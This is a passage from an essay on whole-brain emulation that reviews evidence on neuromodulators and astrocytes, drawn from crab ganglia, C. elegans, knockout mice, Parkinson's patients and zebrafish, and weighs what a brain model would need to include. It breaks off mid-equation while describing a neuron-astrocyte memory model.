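Much of what neuroscientists know about modulators comes from the stomatogastric ganglion, a cluster of 26 to 30 neurons that controls the stomachs of crabs and lobsters. These animals chew food with teeth inside the stomach, using a slow rhythm called the gastric mill, and filter it with a faster one called the pyloric rhythm. In the pyloric rhythm, three groups of neurons fire bursts in turn, repeating the cycle about once a second. The ganglion can keep working in a dish, and researchers have mapped its connections.

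The pyloric rhythm usually stops if researchers block signals from the rest of the nervous system. *Mechanisms for Neuromodulation of Biological Neural Networks* describes how dopamine, serotonin and octopamine (a monoamine common in invertebrates) can each restart it. Although the wiring is the same, each produces a different pattern, with its own speed and set of active neurons.

Dopamine does this by changing many parts of the circuit at once. *Dopamine: a parallel pathway for the modulation of spinal locomotor networks* lists effects on at least four kinds of current in the neurons, on the strength of their synapses, and on the part of the axon where spikes begin. Modulators can also change which circuits a neuron takes part in. The LPG neuron normally fires only with the pyloric rhythm. *Neuropeptide Modulation Enables Biphasic Internetwork Coordination via a Dual-Network Neuron* (Gnanabharathi,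 Fahoum and Blitz, 2024) describes a neuropeptide that makes it also fire with the chewing rhythm, which is about ten times slower.

The effect of that peptide also depends on other chemicals. Fickling, Cook and colleagues (2025) report in *Feeding state-specific hormonal tuning of neural circuit modulation* that the peptide only occasionally started the chewing rhythm in plain salt water. Hormones that vary with whether the crab has recently fed changed how the circuit responded. So a model may need the levels of several chemicals to predict the effect of any one of them.

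Eve Marder, who has studied the ganglion for decades, concludes in *Neuromodulation of neuronal circuits* (2012) that a connectome supplies only a minimal structure, and that modulators determine which working circuit an animal gets from it. The crab evidence supports this well, though the link between modulators and rhythms is less tidy than it first appeared. *Modulation by neuropeptides with overlapping targets results in functional overlap in oscillatory circuit activation* compares three neuropeptides and notes that differences between individual crabs complicate the idea that each modulator has its own characteristic rhythm. Some peptides also act through the same chemical pathway. *Neural circuit regulation by identified modulatory projection neurons* points out that adding a chemical to the dish doesn't always have the same effect as its release by a neuron, because the neuron may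 release it only in certain places and together with other chemicals.

Including neuromodulators in the model as state variables, with rules for their effects, is probably easier than measuring and storing a separate set of circuit parameters for each chemical state. Separate sets might work for a few states, but ten modulators that can each be present or absent already make 1,024 combinations, and real concentrations vary continuously.

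### The same rhythm from different circuits

Circuits with quite different parameters can also produce the same rhythm. Prinz, Bucher and Marder (2004), in *Similar network activity from disparate circuit parameters*, simulated the pyloric circuit as three neurons joined by seven synapses. They used five or six versions of each neuron and five or six strengths for each synapse, ranging from zero to strong enough to control the receiving cell. They ran all 20,250,000 combinations.

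They compared the results with recordings from 99 lobsters, using 15 measurements such as the length of each burst and the gaps between bursts. About 4 million of the model circuits, or 20 per cent, fired in the right order, and 452,516, or 2.2 per cent, also matched the lobsters on every measurement. Each possible combination of neurons could produce the rhythm, and six of the seven synapses could have any of the strengths tested, but the seventh nearly always had to be weak.

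Later models gave similar results. *When can neuronal activity-dependent homeostatic plasticity maintain circuit-level properties?* reports a set of model circuits with very similar pyloric rhythms, although 7 of their 15 parameters varied across more than 94 per cent of the range allowed. Nowotny and Rabinovich, in *Models Wagging the Dog*, questioned whether a large database of models is a good way to find out how much real circuits vary. A model can work with parameters that no lobster would ever develop. However, measurements of crab and lobster neurons show that the same current can be several times stronger in one animal than in another.

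This is encouraging for emulation because a model can work without having every parameter exactly right. Some parameters leave more room for error than others. *Rhythmic circuit function is more robust to changes in synaptic than intrinsic conductances*, a study of a similar three-neuron model, found that the rhythm tolerated changes in the synapses better than changes in the neurons' own currents. If that is true more widely, modellers should put more effort into measuring ion channels, which a connectome doesn't show.

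But the same results make it harder to work out a brain's parameters from its activity. A modeller might adjust a model circuit until its rhythm matches the recordings and end up with any of thousands of solutions. Averaging measurements from several animals may not help. If a circuit works when two parameters multiply to 16, 2 and 8 will work, and so will 8 and 2, but their averages, 5 and 5, multiply to 25. In 2002 Jorge Golowasch and colleagues found this kind of failure in a model neuron, which stopped behaving like the cells it represented when they gave it the average of those cells' currents.

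Circuits that behave alike under normal conditions may respond differently to a modulator. In the ganglion that drives a crab's heart, neurons with different currents normally fire in near-perfect synchrony. Serotonin can disrupt this synchrony, but dopamine preserves it by strengthening the electrical connections between the cells. A model that matched only the normal rhythm could therefore get the response to serotonin wrong.

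Prinz and colleagues suggested also testing models on their responses to modulators. Fewer combinations of parameters would pass if a model had to respond correctly to several modulators as well as produce the normal rhythm. Recordings of a brain in several chemical states, such as asleep, hungry or frightened, could therefore be much more informative for emulation than a longer recording in one state.

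Modulators may also make a circuit's output more similar across animals. In *Convergent Comodulation Reduces Interindividual Variability of Circuit Output*, applying several modulators at moderate concentrations made the pyloric rhythm vary less between crabs. A living circuit always receives a mixture of modulators, so a model without them may be more sensitive to errors in its other parameters than the real circuit is.

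### Signals missing from the worm's connectome

The stomatogastric ganglion is a small part of a crab's nervous system. The long-standing wiring map of the roundworm *C. elegans* lets researchers test how well synapses predict function across most of a brain, and even there they predict it poorly. The sensory neurons that detect a touch on the tail make 31 synapses with 11 classes of neurons, but the worm needs only one of those classes to escape.

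Randi, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Neural signal propagation atlas of Caenorhabditis elegans*, measured how signals travel between neurons in the worm's head. They bred worms whose neurons respond to light and glow more brightly when active. Every 30 seconds they stimulated one neuron with a brief flash and recorded the others. They combined results from 113 worms to cover 23,433 pairs of neurons, or 66 per cent of all possible pairs in the head.

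In 1,310 of these pairs, or 6 per cent, stimulating one neuron reliably changed the activity of the other. The statistical test was strict, so the true number is probably higher. Many neurons joined by a synapse had no detectable effect on each other. A signal can travel by several routes, and the effects may cancel out, so this needn't mean that the connectome is wrong.

Randi and colleagues therefore built a model from the connectome that allowed for every route. They used the number of synapses as the strength of each connection and gene activity to guess whether it was excitatory or inhibitory. Pairs that the model predicted would respond strongly tended to do so, but overall its predictions were less accurate than assuming the same average response for every pair. Adjusting the strength and sign of every connection to fit the data improved the match, though it remained poor.

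To find out whether signals outside the synapses were partly responsible, they repeated the experiment in 18 mutant worms that lacked UNC-31, a protein that dense-core vesicles need to release their contents. The mutants' brains matched the connectome somewhat better, as one would expect if the normal worms had signals that the connectome missed. The match was still poor, so these signals explain only part of the difference. Some of the rest may come from the model's assumptions about timing and the properties of neurons.

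The clearest case was a neuron called RID, which has few outgoing synapses but makes several neuropeptides. Stimulating RID had a strong effect on three types of neurons that the connectome model predicted would not respond. All three have receptors for RID's peptides, and their responses shrank or disappeared in the mutants.

A wider search found 53 pairs of neurons with a reliable connection in normal worms and none in the mutants. That is about 4 per cent of the 1,310 connected pairs, but the count excludes pairs that use both synapses and peptides, and pairs with unclear evidence. Signals within these 53 pairs were about as fast as those within the other pairs, and some arrived in less than a second. A modeller therefore can't assume that neuropeptides only set a slow background for the faster signals at synapses.

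The worms were held still during the experiment, and this strain crawled several times more slowly than normal worms even when free to move. Randi and colleagues also warn that fast peptide signals may be easier to send in such a small animal. In a larger brain, a peptide can reach nearby cells just as quickly, but it would take far too long to diffuse between regions.

The measured signals were better than the connectome at predicting which neurons would be active together in an unstimulated worm. An emulator could therefore use this kind of atlas to correct a model built from wiring. Making one for a human brain would be much harder, since it has about 7 × 10<sup>21</sup> ordered pairs of neurons.

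### A map of possible peptide signals

Another approach is to work out from genes which neurons could signal to each other. In *The neuropeptidergic connectome of C. elegans*, Ripoll-Sánchez, Watteyne and colleagues (2023) began with laboratory tests of which peptides activate which receptors. They kept 92 combinations of peptide and receptor genes in which the peptide activated the receptor at realistic concentrations. Then they used data on gene activity to list the neurons that make each peptide and those that have its receptor. They counted a neuron from the first group as connected to one from the second if the peptide could plausibly travel between them.

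If peptides travel only between neurons whose fibres run in the same bundle, the peptide map contains 34 per cent of all possible connections. If they can travel anywhere within one region of the body (head, middle or tail), it contains 44 per cent. The network of chemical synapses contains only 2.5 per cent. The peptide map also links neurons that are isolated in the connectome, such as the two CAN neurons, which have no chemical synapses.

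The map shows where peptides could carry signals, but many of these links may do little in practice, because a neuron may rarely release the peptide or too little may arrive to matter. Comparing the map with the 53 pairs from the mutant experiment gives some sense of how many more signals are possible than have been demonstrated. But neither number is a good estimate of how many peptide links an emulation would need.

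Sunil, Benali and Moutuou (2026), in *Thermodynamic connectivity reveals functional specialization and multiplex organization of extrasynaptic signaling*, compared the peptide map with the routes signals could take through the synapses. They found that 5,254 peptide links followed routes favoured by the detailed wiring, mostly in circuits for movement. Another 42,022 didn't depend on that detail and often involved neurons that control states such as sleep and arousal. A further 6,759 joined neurons with no matching route through the synapses. The three neurons a worm can't live without, the two CAN neurons and M4, have few synapses but many links of this last kind.

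These categories depend on the peptide map being right. The map Sunil and colleagues used has 54,035 links, whereas one with 44 per cent of possible connections would have about 40,000, so theirs seems to allow peptides to travel further. The links' importance for keeping the worm alive also doesn't prove that an emulation needs them. For example, M4 helps the worm swallow, which a model without a body doesn't need to do. Such links may have a support role in some models and be essential in a model of the whole animal.

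A model can sometimes work well without an explicit term for modulators. Morrison and Young (2025), in *A data-driven biophysical network model reproduces C. elegans premotor neural dynamics*, simulated 15 neurons that control whether a worm crawls forwards or backwards. The model had no separate term for peptides or monoamines, and it switched between the two directions much as real worms do. However, Morrison and Young fitted the strengths of its synapses to recordings of worms whose modulators were working normally. They also fed it the recorded activity of 112 other neurons, which already included any effect of modulators on those neurons. The result suggests that a model of part of a brain in familiar conditions can treat modulators as fixed parameters, but it is little evidence that a model of a whole brain, which has to produce all its own activity, can do the same.

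### Mice that cannot make dopamine

Researchers can remove a modulator from a mammal and see what the animal can still do. In 1995, Qun-Yong Zhou and Richard Palmiter made mice without dopamine. They disabled the gene for an enzyme that makes L-DOPA, which cells convert into dopamine, and restored it only in the cells that make noradrenaline. The mice seemed normal at birth. Within a few weeks they hardly moved and stopped eating, and they died unless the researchers gave them L-DOPA. After an injection they moved about and ate for several hours, then stopped again.

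These mice could still eat and tell what they liked. In 2003 Claire Cannon and Palmiter found that the mice still preferred sweet water to plain water, although they started drinking less often. Two years later, Siobhan Robinson and colleagues tested whether such mice could learn which arm of a maze contained food. Without dopamine the mice would not normally explore the maze, so the researchers gave them caffeine to make them active. The mice appeared to learn little during training, but when they later received L-DOPA, they went to the correct arm, which showed that they had learned where the food was.

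So the mice mainly lacked initiative, and they could learn more than their behaviour showed. The same might be true of an emulation without dopamine. If it did nothing, researchers might wrongly conclude that it couldn't perceive or remember.

The result is also a problem for the simplest version of the three-factor rule, in which dopamine is always necessary for learning from rewards. Caffeine may have replaced some of dopamine's effects inside cells, or the mice may have learned the location by some other rule. Either way, making every synapse in a model depend on dopamine would be a mistake.

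Dopamine matters for some kinds of thinking. In 1979 Thomas Brozoski and colleagues removed most of it from part of the prefrontal cortex of monkeys. The monkeys then did badly at remembering a location for a few seconds, almost as badly as if they had lost that piece of cortex. They could still move and look for food, so the loss was in cognition rather than initiative. L-DOPA reversed much of it.

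### Mice without serotonin, noradrenaline or histamine

Mice survive the loss of brain serotonin better than the loss of dopamine. In 2009 Natalia Alenina and colleagues bred mice that couldn't make serotonin in the brain. About half died within four weeks and the rest grew slowly, but many reached adulthood and had young. The mothers took poor care of their young, and few survived. A later study by Valentina Mosienko and colleagues found that such mice were unusually aggressive and less anxious on some tests.

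Losing serotonin neurons also affects memory in mice. In 2008 Jin-Xia Dai and colleagues found that mice without these neurons learned to find a hidden platform in a pool of water as well as normal mice did, but were worse at remembering its location later. Their memory of a place where they had received a shock was stronger than normal. An emulation without serotonin might therefore be able to think and learn but have a different temperament and remember different things, which would be a serious fault in a copy of a particular person.

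In 1995, Steven Thomas and colleagues found that mice without noradrenaline mostly die before birth. They apparently die of heart failure, so their deaths are weak evidence about what a brain needs. The researchers saved many by giving the pregnant mothers a drug that the body turns into noradrenaline. As adults, these mice can learn, but in 2004 Charles Murchison and colleagues found that they had trouble recalling some recent memories of places. Restoring noradrenaline before the test corrected this, so the memories had been stored.

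Losing histamine has milder effects. Mice without it can live and breed normally, but Régis Parmentier and colleagues reported in 2002 that these mice had trouble staying awake when they needed to be alert, for example in an unfamiliar cage.

All these mice had their whole development to adjust to the loss, so other systems may have taken over some of the missing modulator's work. Rats that lose most of their dopamine neurons as adults often stop eating, but rats that lose a similar share soon after birth usually keep eating and grow up. Timing matters for serotonin too. When Melissa Whitney and colleagues disabled serotonin production in adult mice in 2016, the mice became overactive and their daily rhythms changed.

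Leaving serotonin out of an emulation of an adult brain would suddenly remove it from a brain that had developed with it. Mice that never had serotonin may therefore make leaving it out look safer than it is.

### L-DOPA in patients

People with Parkinson's disease gradually lose dopamine neurons. They become slow and stiff and may find it hard to start a movement. L-DOPA helps because the remaining cells turn it into dopamine.

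The most striking cases were survivors of encephalitis lethargica, an epidemic illness of the 1910s and 1920s that left some people almost motionless for decades. The neurologist Oliver Sacks gave L-DOPA to a group of them in New York in 1969 and described the results in *Awakenings* (1973). Many began to walk and talk again, although severe side effects such as tics and agitation often followed. One patient, whom Sacks called Leonard L., could hardly speak or move before treatment, but he read a great deal and could spell out his thoughts on a letter board. His case shows that someone can lose nearly all outward initiative while remaining intelligent and aware, but not that a person can think without any dopamine, because his disease had not destroyed all of his.

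Keeping dopamine at a constant level in an emulation would be a milder simplification than removing it, and patients also provide some evidence on whether this could work. Apomorphine, a drug that activates dopamine receptors directly, can improve movement even when a pump delivers it at a steady rate. Having enough of the signal therefore seems to matter more for movement than its exact timing.

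A model with constant dopamine might move well but still fail to learn from its mistakes. In 2004 Michael Frank, Lauren Seeberger and Randall O'Reilly asked Parkinson's patients to learn which of two symbols was more often correct. Patients off medication learned better from being told they were wrong, while those on it learned better from being told they were right. This fits the three-factor rule, because medication could offset the brief drops in dopamine that normally follow a disappointment.

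### A few global signals or many specific ones

The simplest way to include modulators is to give each one a single level for the whole brain. The worm's monoamines look suited to this. *The Multilayer Connectome of Caenorhabditis elegans* (Bentley, Branicky and colleagues, 2016) found that only 18 of its 302 neurons release monoamines, while 83 per cent have receptors for at least one. About 96 per cent of the possible links from releasing cells to cells with matching receptors have no corresponding synapse. Small groups of cells, including the brainstem groups that control arousal, also broadcast monoamines through mammalian brains.

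But a modulator's global level doesn't affect every cell in the same way. Dopamine tends to make neurons in the striatum more excitable if they have D1 receptors and less excitable if they have D2 receptors, so modelling it as a single change in gain for the whole region would get one of these groups wrong. In crabs, six modulators act on the same current, but each affects a different set of neurons because the neurons have different receptors. *The Neuromodulatory Role of the Noradrenergic and Cholinergic Systems and Their Interplay*, a review of noradrenaline and acetylcholine in mammals, concludes that their effects depend so much on place, timing and receptor that it is difficult to generalize about either.

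The level can also differ between regions. In 2001 Roshan Cools and colleagues found that L-DOPA helped people with Parkinson's disease to switch between tasks but made them worse at noticing when a choice was no longer rewarded. A likely explanation is that the disease damages some parts of the striatum before others, so a dose that corrects the dopamine shortage in one part is too high for another.

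A reasonable compromise is to store a few levels for each region and let each type of cell respond in its own way. For example, the gain of cell type i could be

g<sub>i</sub> = 1 + a<sub>i1</sub>m<sub>1</sub> + a<sub>i2</sub>m<sub>2</sub> + …

where m<sub>1</sub> and m<sub>2</sub> are the levels of two modulators compared with normal, and a<sub>i1</sub> and a<sub>i2</sub> say how strongly the cell responds to each. If D1 cells have a value of 0.3 for dopamine and D2 cells have −0.3, a rise of 1 in dopamine changes their gains to 1.3 and 0.7. With 3,000 types of cell and 100 modulators, a model would need 300,000 such numbers for gain, and similar sets for thresholds and synapses. That is a lot to measure but very little compared with the number of synapses.

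Some researchers already model neuromodulation as more than a change in gain. *Dopaminergic and Cholinergic Modulation of Large Scale Networks in silico Using Snudda* describes software for detailed models of the striatum, in which dopamine acts on each kind of ion channel separately. The researchers adjusted these effects until the model cells responded like real ones. This approach requires multi-compartment neurons and experiments on each type of cell.

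Neuropeptides are harder to reduce to one level per region, because most neurons in the mouse cortex release several and have receptors for several. A modeller could divide the brain into small cubes and track the concentration of each peptide in every cube. A 1.2-litre human brain contains about 1.2 billion cubes 100 micrometres wide. Updating 100 peptides in each cube ten times a second, at ten operations per update, would take about 10<sup>13</sup> operations per second. Cubes 10 micrometres wide would require about 10<sup>16</sup> operations per second, ten times the figure Carlsmith thought would probably be enough for the whole brain.

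Computing power therefore limits how finely a model can track peptides, but not whether it can include them. Finding out what peptides do is the bigger obstacle, as Sandberg and Bostrom expected. Maps of gene activity can show which receptors a cell probably has, but not how much a given dose changes the cell's gain, or what happens when several modulators act together. The formula above adds the modulators' effects, although two peptides that use the same pathway may do little more together than either does alone. Noradrenaline also changes neurons by acting on astrocytes, so a model that lists only the receptors on neurons would leave out part of its effect.

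## Astrocytes and other glia in behaviour, memory and models

The main kinds of glia are astrocytes, whose fine branches surround synapses; oligodendrocytes, which wrap axons in a fatty sheath called myelin; and microglia, the brain's immune cells. Neuroscientists long regarded almost everything these cells do as support for neurons. Much of the evidence that astrocytes do more comes from experiments with noradrenaline.

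### Feeding neurons and signalling to them

Astrocytes do some work that a computer model can ignore. They store nearly all the brain's glycogen, its main energy reserve, and can turn it into lactate, which neurons use as fuel. In *Astrocytes as Active Participants in Memory*, Meron Asher and Goshen (2025) review experiments in which animals formed poor long-term memories when their astrocytes couldn't supply lactate. Pyruvate and a ketone body, which neurons can also use as fuel, rescued memory too, so the problem was probably a lack of energy, which simulated neurons can't experience, rather than the loss of a lactate signal. Lactate may still matter to a model, though, because it also switches on some genes that help synapses change.

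Astrocytes also clear glutamate after a synapse releases it. A model can represent this with a fixed parameter for how quickly the signal fades, at least in a short run, but the parameter may change over longer periods. Meron Asher and Goshen describe a study in which fear training made the finest branches of hippocampal astrocytes pull back from synapses, which let glutamate spread further.

Noradrenaline can trigger both support and signalling in the same cell. According to *Emerging roles of astrocytes in hippocampal circuitry and behavior*, noradrenaline makes hippocampal astrocytes release lactate through one type of receptor and ATP through another. Lactate provides support, while ATP, which carries energy inside cells, can act as a signal outside them. A modeller could therefore leave out the lactate and keep the ATP.

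Astrocytes respond to chemicals with a rise in their internal calcium level, not with spikes like those of neurons. The rise lasts for seconds or longer, occurs in one branch or throughout the cell, and can make the astrocyte release chemicals of its own. Each astrocyte has its own territory, which in the mouse hippocampus contains about 100,000 synapses.

### Why a zebrafish gives up

The most complete account of astrocytes affecting behaviour comes from young zebrafish, which swim to keep up when the scene around them drifts forwards. Researchers hold a fish still in gel with its tail free and project drifting stripes beneath it. At first, each flick of the tail moves the stripes backwards, as if the fish had swum forwards. Then they switch this feedback off, so swimming no longer affects the stripes. The fish struggles harder for a while, then gives up and stays still for tens of seconds.

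In 2019 Yu Mu and colleagues found that failed swims activate noradrenaline neurons in the fish's hindbrain. The noradrenaline raises calcium in radial astroglia, cells similar to mammalian astrocytes, and the calcium builds up as failures repeat. Artificially raising the calcium made fish stop swimming, and preventing the rise kept them swimming. Only neurons can control the muscles, so the astroglia had to affect neurons somehow.

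In *Norepinephrine changes behavioral state through astroglial purinergic signaling*, Chen, Duque and colleagues (2025) worked out the missing steps. (Norepinephrine is another name for noradrenaline.) The table lists the main tests.

| Step | What the researchers did | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Noradrenaline acts on astroglia | Blocked α<sub>1</sub> receptors with a drug | Fish struggled as hard as usual but gave up less |
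| Calcium rises in astroglia | Added a protein that pumps calcium out of astroglia only | ATP rose less and fish stayed still for less time |
| Astroglia release ATP | Activated astroglia while a drug kept neurons from firing | ATP still rose |
| Enzymes turn ATP into adenosine | Blocked one of the two enzymes | Fish gave up less |
| Adenosine acts on neurons | Blocked adenosine receptors with caffeine | Fish struggled as often but gave up less |
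| Certain hindbrain neurons stop the swimming | Recorded these neurons before and after caffeine | Their activity after a struggle was weaker and shorter |

Most of the behavioural tests used about 15 fish per group, and the recordings used about five. Some of the drugs also have other effects. Caffeine, for example, acts on more than adenosine receptors. But the calcium pump was present only in astroglia, and tests with more specific drugs implicated the A<sub>2B</sub> adenosine receptor. Blocking the receptors for ATP itself didn't keep the fish swimming. The case for the whole chain is therefore strong, although Chen and colleagues could not rule out that other brain regions also help to suppress swimming.

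The initial struggle depends on different noradrenaline receptors, since blocking β receptors weakened it and blocking α<sub>1</sub> receptors did not. Noradrenaline therefore makes the fish try harder immediately and also starts a slower process that later makes it stop.

A model needs only one slow state variable to reproduce this pattern. Let N be the level of noradrenaline, *a* the adenosine that builds up because of it, and D the drive to swim:

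D = 1 + 0.5N − 6a

τ da/dt = −a + N

The fish swims whenever the drive, D, is above zero. Suppose τ is 20 seconds, and failure raises N from 0 to 1 for 15 seconds. D jumps from 1 to 1.5, drops below zero after about 6 seconds, and stays there until 38 seconds, 23 seconds after the noradrenaline has gone. If the modeller leaves out *a*, the fish struggles for 15 seconds, then returns to normal swimming without ever giving up. The numbers are invented, but no choice of numbers would produce the delayed stop if noradrenaline could only excite the fish directly.

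These equations don't include astroglia. A modeller could treat the delay as a property of noradrenaline, and the model fish would still give up at the right time. But it wouldn't respond correctly to caffeine unless the modeller added a separate effect of adenosine. The model would also fail if the astroglia combined noradrenaline with some other input, as astrocytes in the mouse amygdala appear to do.

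### Noradrenaline at mouse synapses

A similar chain operates at synapses in the mouse hippocampus. *Norepinephrine Signals Through Astrocytes To Modulate Synapses* (Lefton, Wu and colleagues, 2024; published in *Science* in 2025) reports that noradrenaline weakened synapses in living slices of hippocampus by making the sending neuron less likely to release its transmitter. Noradrenaline did this through astrocytes, rather than by binding to receptors on neurons as neuroscientists had assumed for decades.

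To test this, Lefton and colleagues first used a protein that reduced the astrocytes' calcium response to noradrenaline by about three-quarters. Noradrenaline then weakened the synapses by only 4.8 per cent, compared with roughly 23 per cent in ordinary slices. Two other ways of suppressing the calcium gave much the same result. The remaining effect could have come from the calcium that was left or from noradrenaline acting directly on neurons.

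Next, they deleted the gene for the relevant receptor, α<sub>1A</sub>, from one type of cell at a time. Deleting it from neurons made no difference, but deleting it from astrocytes abolished the effect. Neither deletion reached every cell, so some neurons may have kept their receptors. However, a DNA test showed that the amount of intact gene fell by 46 per cent after deletion from neurons and 37 per cent after deletion from astrocytes. This suggested that the deletion was at least as thorough in neurons, so incomplete deletion is unlikely to explain the difference.

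The later steps also resemble those in the fish. Noradrenaline had no effect if the researchers blocked A<sub>1</sub> adenosine receptors, added an enzyme that destroys adenosine, or used mice that couldn't make adenosine from ATP outside their cells. When they stimulated the noradrenaline fibres with light once a second, the synapses weakened within 20 seconds and recovered within two minutes of the light going off.

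This could mislead a modeller who used maps of gene activity to decide how neurons respond to noradrenaline. The α<sub>1A</sub> receptor normally raises calcium in a cell, which should increase transmitter release at a nerve ending. A modeller who found the receptor in neurons might therefore make noradrenaline strengthen these synapses, when it weakens them.

The slice experiments showed one effect at one kind of synapse, and noradrenaline may still act directly on neurons in other ways. Lefton and colleagues recommend checking whether it changes how excitable neurons are. They also note that astrocytes respond to dopamine, serotonin and acetylcholine, so some effects that neuroscientists attribute to those chemicals acting on neurons may also involve astrocytes.

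### Astrocytes that help mice remember

Mice freeze when they return to a box where they have had mild electric shocks, so researchers use freezing as a measure of memory. In 2024 Michael Williamson, Wookbong Kwon and colleagues used this test to look for astrocytes involved in a particular memory. They tagged astrocytes that switched on *Fos*, a gene that also becomes active in neurons during learning. According to The Transmitter's *Astrocytes star in memory storage, recall*, 2 to 3 per cent of astrocytes in the hippocampus had switched on *Fos* an hour and a half after the shocks. The tagging, which picks up cells over a longer period, marked 10 to 20 per cent in two parts of the hippocampus.

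When the researchers later used a drug to activate the tagged astrocytes, the mice froze in a box where they had never been shocked. Li and Cui (2025), in *The Emerging Role of Astrocytes in Learning and Memory Recall*, note that activating hippocampal astrocytes in general did not change behaviour. The result therefore depends on which astrocytes are active, so a model with a single astrocyte signal for the whole hippocampus couldn't reproduce it.

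Removing a gene called *NFIA* from the tagged astrocytes had the opposite effect, and the mice froze less in the original box. Baylor College of Medicine's *Brain stars hold our memories* reports that they could still recall other memories. Directly activating the engram neurons, which had been active during learning, made the mice freeze again. Enough of the memory had evidently survived in the neurons to make them freeze, and the mice mainly had trouble recalling it without normal astrocytes.

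Another of the team's experiments is harder to interpret. Removing *Fos* from astrocytes impaired memory and the strengthening of synapses, but the researchers removed it before the mice had learned anything. The neuroscientist Yongjie Yang told The Transmitter that this might have disrupted the astrocytes' general upkeep of the brain. In that case, the result would be evidence that astrocytes play a support role.

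Dewa, Kaseda and colleagues (2025), in *The astrocytic ensemble acts as a multiday trace to stabilize memory*, looked for tagged astrocytes across most of the mouse brain. They let the mice get used to the box before shocking them, because a new place can activate *Fos* in astrocytes by itself. The shocks activated very few astrocytes, but many more became active when the mice returned to the box a day later, especially in the amygdala, a region important for fear.

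The delay seems to come from a slow change in the astrocytes. After the shocks, activity of the gene for the β<sub>1</sub> noradrenaline receptor roughly doubled in the amygdala's astrocytes, stayed high for three days and was back to normal by day 14. The shocks had therefore made these cells more sensitive to the noradrenaline released when the mice returned. Activating either the noradrenaline neurons or the local amygdala neurons alone tagged few astrocytes, but activating both tagged many. A model that treated the astrocytes as a simple delay on noradrenaline would leave out this need for both inputs.

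Suppressing the tagged astrocytes' response to chemical signals reduced freezing when the mice returned a second time. Dewa and colleagues also gave astrocytes extra β<sub>1</sub> receptors, which roughly tripled the number of astrocytes that became active at recall. After weak training with a single shock, these mice froze as much as other mice on their first return but more on their second. After strong training, they also froze more in a different, harmless box. An overly strong astrocyte response may therefore make a memory less precise.

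Dewa and colleagues concluded that the astrocytes probably don't store what happened, because interfering with them left the first recall unchanged. The team compared the change in receptors to the eligibility trace at a synapse, but one that lasts days rather than seconds.

Some researchers regard astrocytes as part of the physical trace of a memory. *Are parts of the memory trace found in the ‘astroengram?’* (Brzostowicki, 2026) describes experiments by Marta Navarrete's group on mice that had learned where to find sugar water. Reactivating astrocytes tagged during learning strengthened the mice's preference for one dispenser, and silencing them weakened it. Navarrete considers astrocytes necessary and sufficient for memory. Jun Nagai, who led the study by Dewa and colleagues, thinks it is "too early to say astrocytes are part of the engram".

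The disagreement is hard to settle because activating astrocytes also activates neurons. Researchers would need to activate the tagged astrocytes while keeping the engram neurons silent, then see whether the mouse remembered. Ciaran Murphy-Royal, who studies astrocytes and stress, expects it would not, because those neurons make the mouse freeze. Murphy-Royal also points out that astrocytes might regulate fear in general, in which case a mouse could freeze without recalling anything.

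An emulation may need these astrocytes on either view, but it would need different data about them. If they only make a memory easier to recall or more stable, a general rule for how they change might be enough, and some errors in their starting values would fade within weeks. If they store part of what the person remembers, someone would have to measure them in that person's brain.

Any such store is probably small compared with what the synapses hold, unless each astrocyte can hold a great deal. If each of the brain's roughly 10<sup>11</sup> glial cells stored one number, such as its sensitivity to noradrenaline, there would be at most a thousandth as many stored numbers as synapses.

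### Mice without most of their astrocyte calcium signals

Petravicz, Boyt and McCarthy (2014), in *Astrocyte IP3R2-dependent Ca2+ signaling is not a major modulator of neuronal pathways*, tested whether mice need calcium signals in astrocytes to behave normally. They found no difference in behaviour between ordinary mice and mice bred to lack IP3R2, the channel that releases most of the calcium in astrocytes. The number of astrocytes with the channel fell by 82 per cent in the hippocampus and 90 per cent in the cortex. A mixture of three drugs that normally raises calcium did so in 84 of 97 astrocytes from ordinary mice, but in only 2 of 63 from the mice without the channel.

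The mice nevertheless did as well as their normal littermates on every test. In a raised maze with open and walled arms, they spent 29.9 per cent of their time in the open arms, compared with 32.8 per cent for the littermates. With about 25 mice in each group, this difference was well within chance. They moved and reacted to loud noises normally, and learned to find a hidden platform in a pool of water. When the researchers moved the platform, the mice learned the new location too.

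One of the tests resembled the zebrafish experiment. A mouse hung by its tail struggles at first and then goes limp, and researchers measure how long it stays still. If the pathway found in fish did the same job in mice, the mice without IP3R2 should have struggled for longer, but they didn't. The pathway may suppress different behaviour in mammals, or enough of it may have survived in these mice to do the same job, but the result is a good reason not to assume that the finding about giving up in fish applies to mice.

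A common reply is that the mice still had some astrocyte calcium signals, because calcium can also enter from outside the cell or through other channels. In *IP3R2-Mediated Astrocytic Ca2+ Transients Are Critical to Sustain Modulatory Effects of Locomotion*, Fernández de la Puebla, Zhang and colleagues (2025) recorded astrocytes and neurons together in six ordinary mice and five that lacked IP3R2, in a part of the cortex that receives signals from the whiskers. Astrocyte calcium rose in both groups when the mice ran or moved their whiskers, but running significantly changed the activity of neurons only in the ordinary mice.

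So losing IP3R2 can alter the cortex even if some astrocyte calcium remains. The study was small, though, and its mice lacked the channel throughout the body. Petravicz and colleagues had avoided such mice because the loss might affect other organs. Even if running affects these neurons differently, the mouse might not behave differently in a maze.

Astrocytes have internal signals other than calcium. Dewa and colleagues found that noradrenaline could switch on *Fos* in cultured astrocytes through one of these, cAMP, even after they had removed the calcium. Removing a calcium channel therefore doesn't silence astrocytes completely.

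The tests may also have missed some effects on memory. Petravicz and colleagues tested mice's memory of the platform on the day they finished learning its position. Meron Asher and Goshen cite a 2019 study by António Pinto-Duarte and colleagues, who found that mice without IP3R2 had trouble with older memories, including those of places and frightening events. Both results could be right if astrocyte calcium matters more for keeping memories than for forming them.

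The knockout mice are still the best evidence that an animal can perceive, move and learn with very little of this signalling. An emulation without it could probably do the same, although its long-term memory might suffer. But these mice, like the mice that couldn't make serotonin, had time to adjust as they grew up.

### A model in which astrocytes store memories

None of these experiments requires an astrocyte to store more than a few numbers. Kozachkov, Slotine and Krotov (2023) propose in *Neuron-Astrocyte Associative Memory* that it could store far more, and their model shows how. The model contains N neurons and one astrocyte, which has a branch around every synapse. Each neuron, synapse and branch has its own state variable.

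For neuron *i*, the voltage x<sub>i</sub> follows

τ<sub>n</sub> dx<sub>i</sub>/dt = −λx<sub>i</sub> + Σ<sub>j</sub> g(s<sub>ij</sub>)φ(x<sub>j</sub>) + b<sub>i</sub>

Here φ turns a neuron's voltage into a firing rate, g(s<sub>ij</sub>) is the strength of the synapse between neurons *i* and *j*, b<sub>i</sub> is a constant input, and λ sets how fast the voltage leaks away. If the synapses were fixed, this would be an ordinary network of firing-rate units. But the state s<sub>ij</sub> of each synapse also changes:

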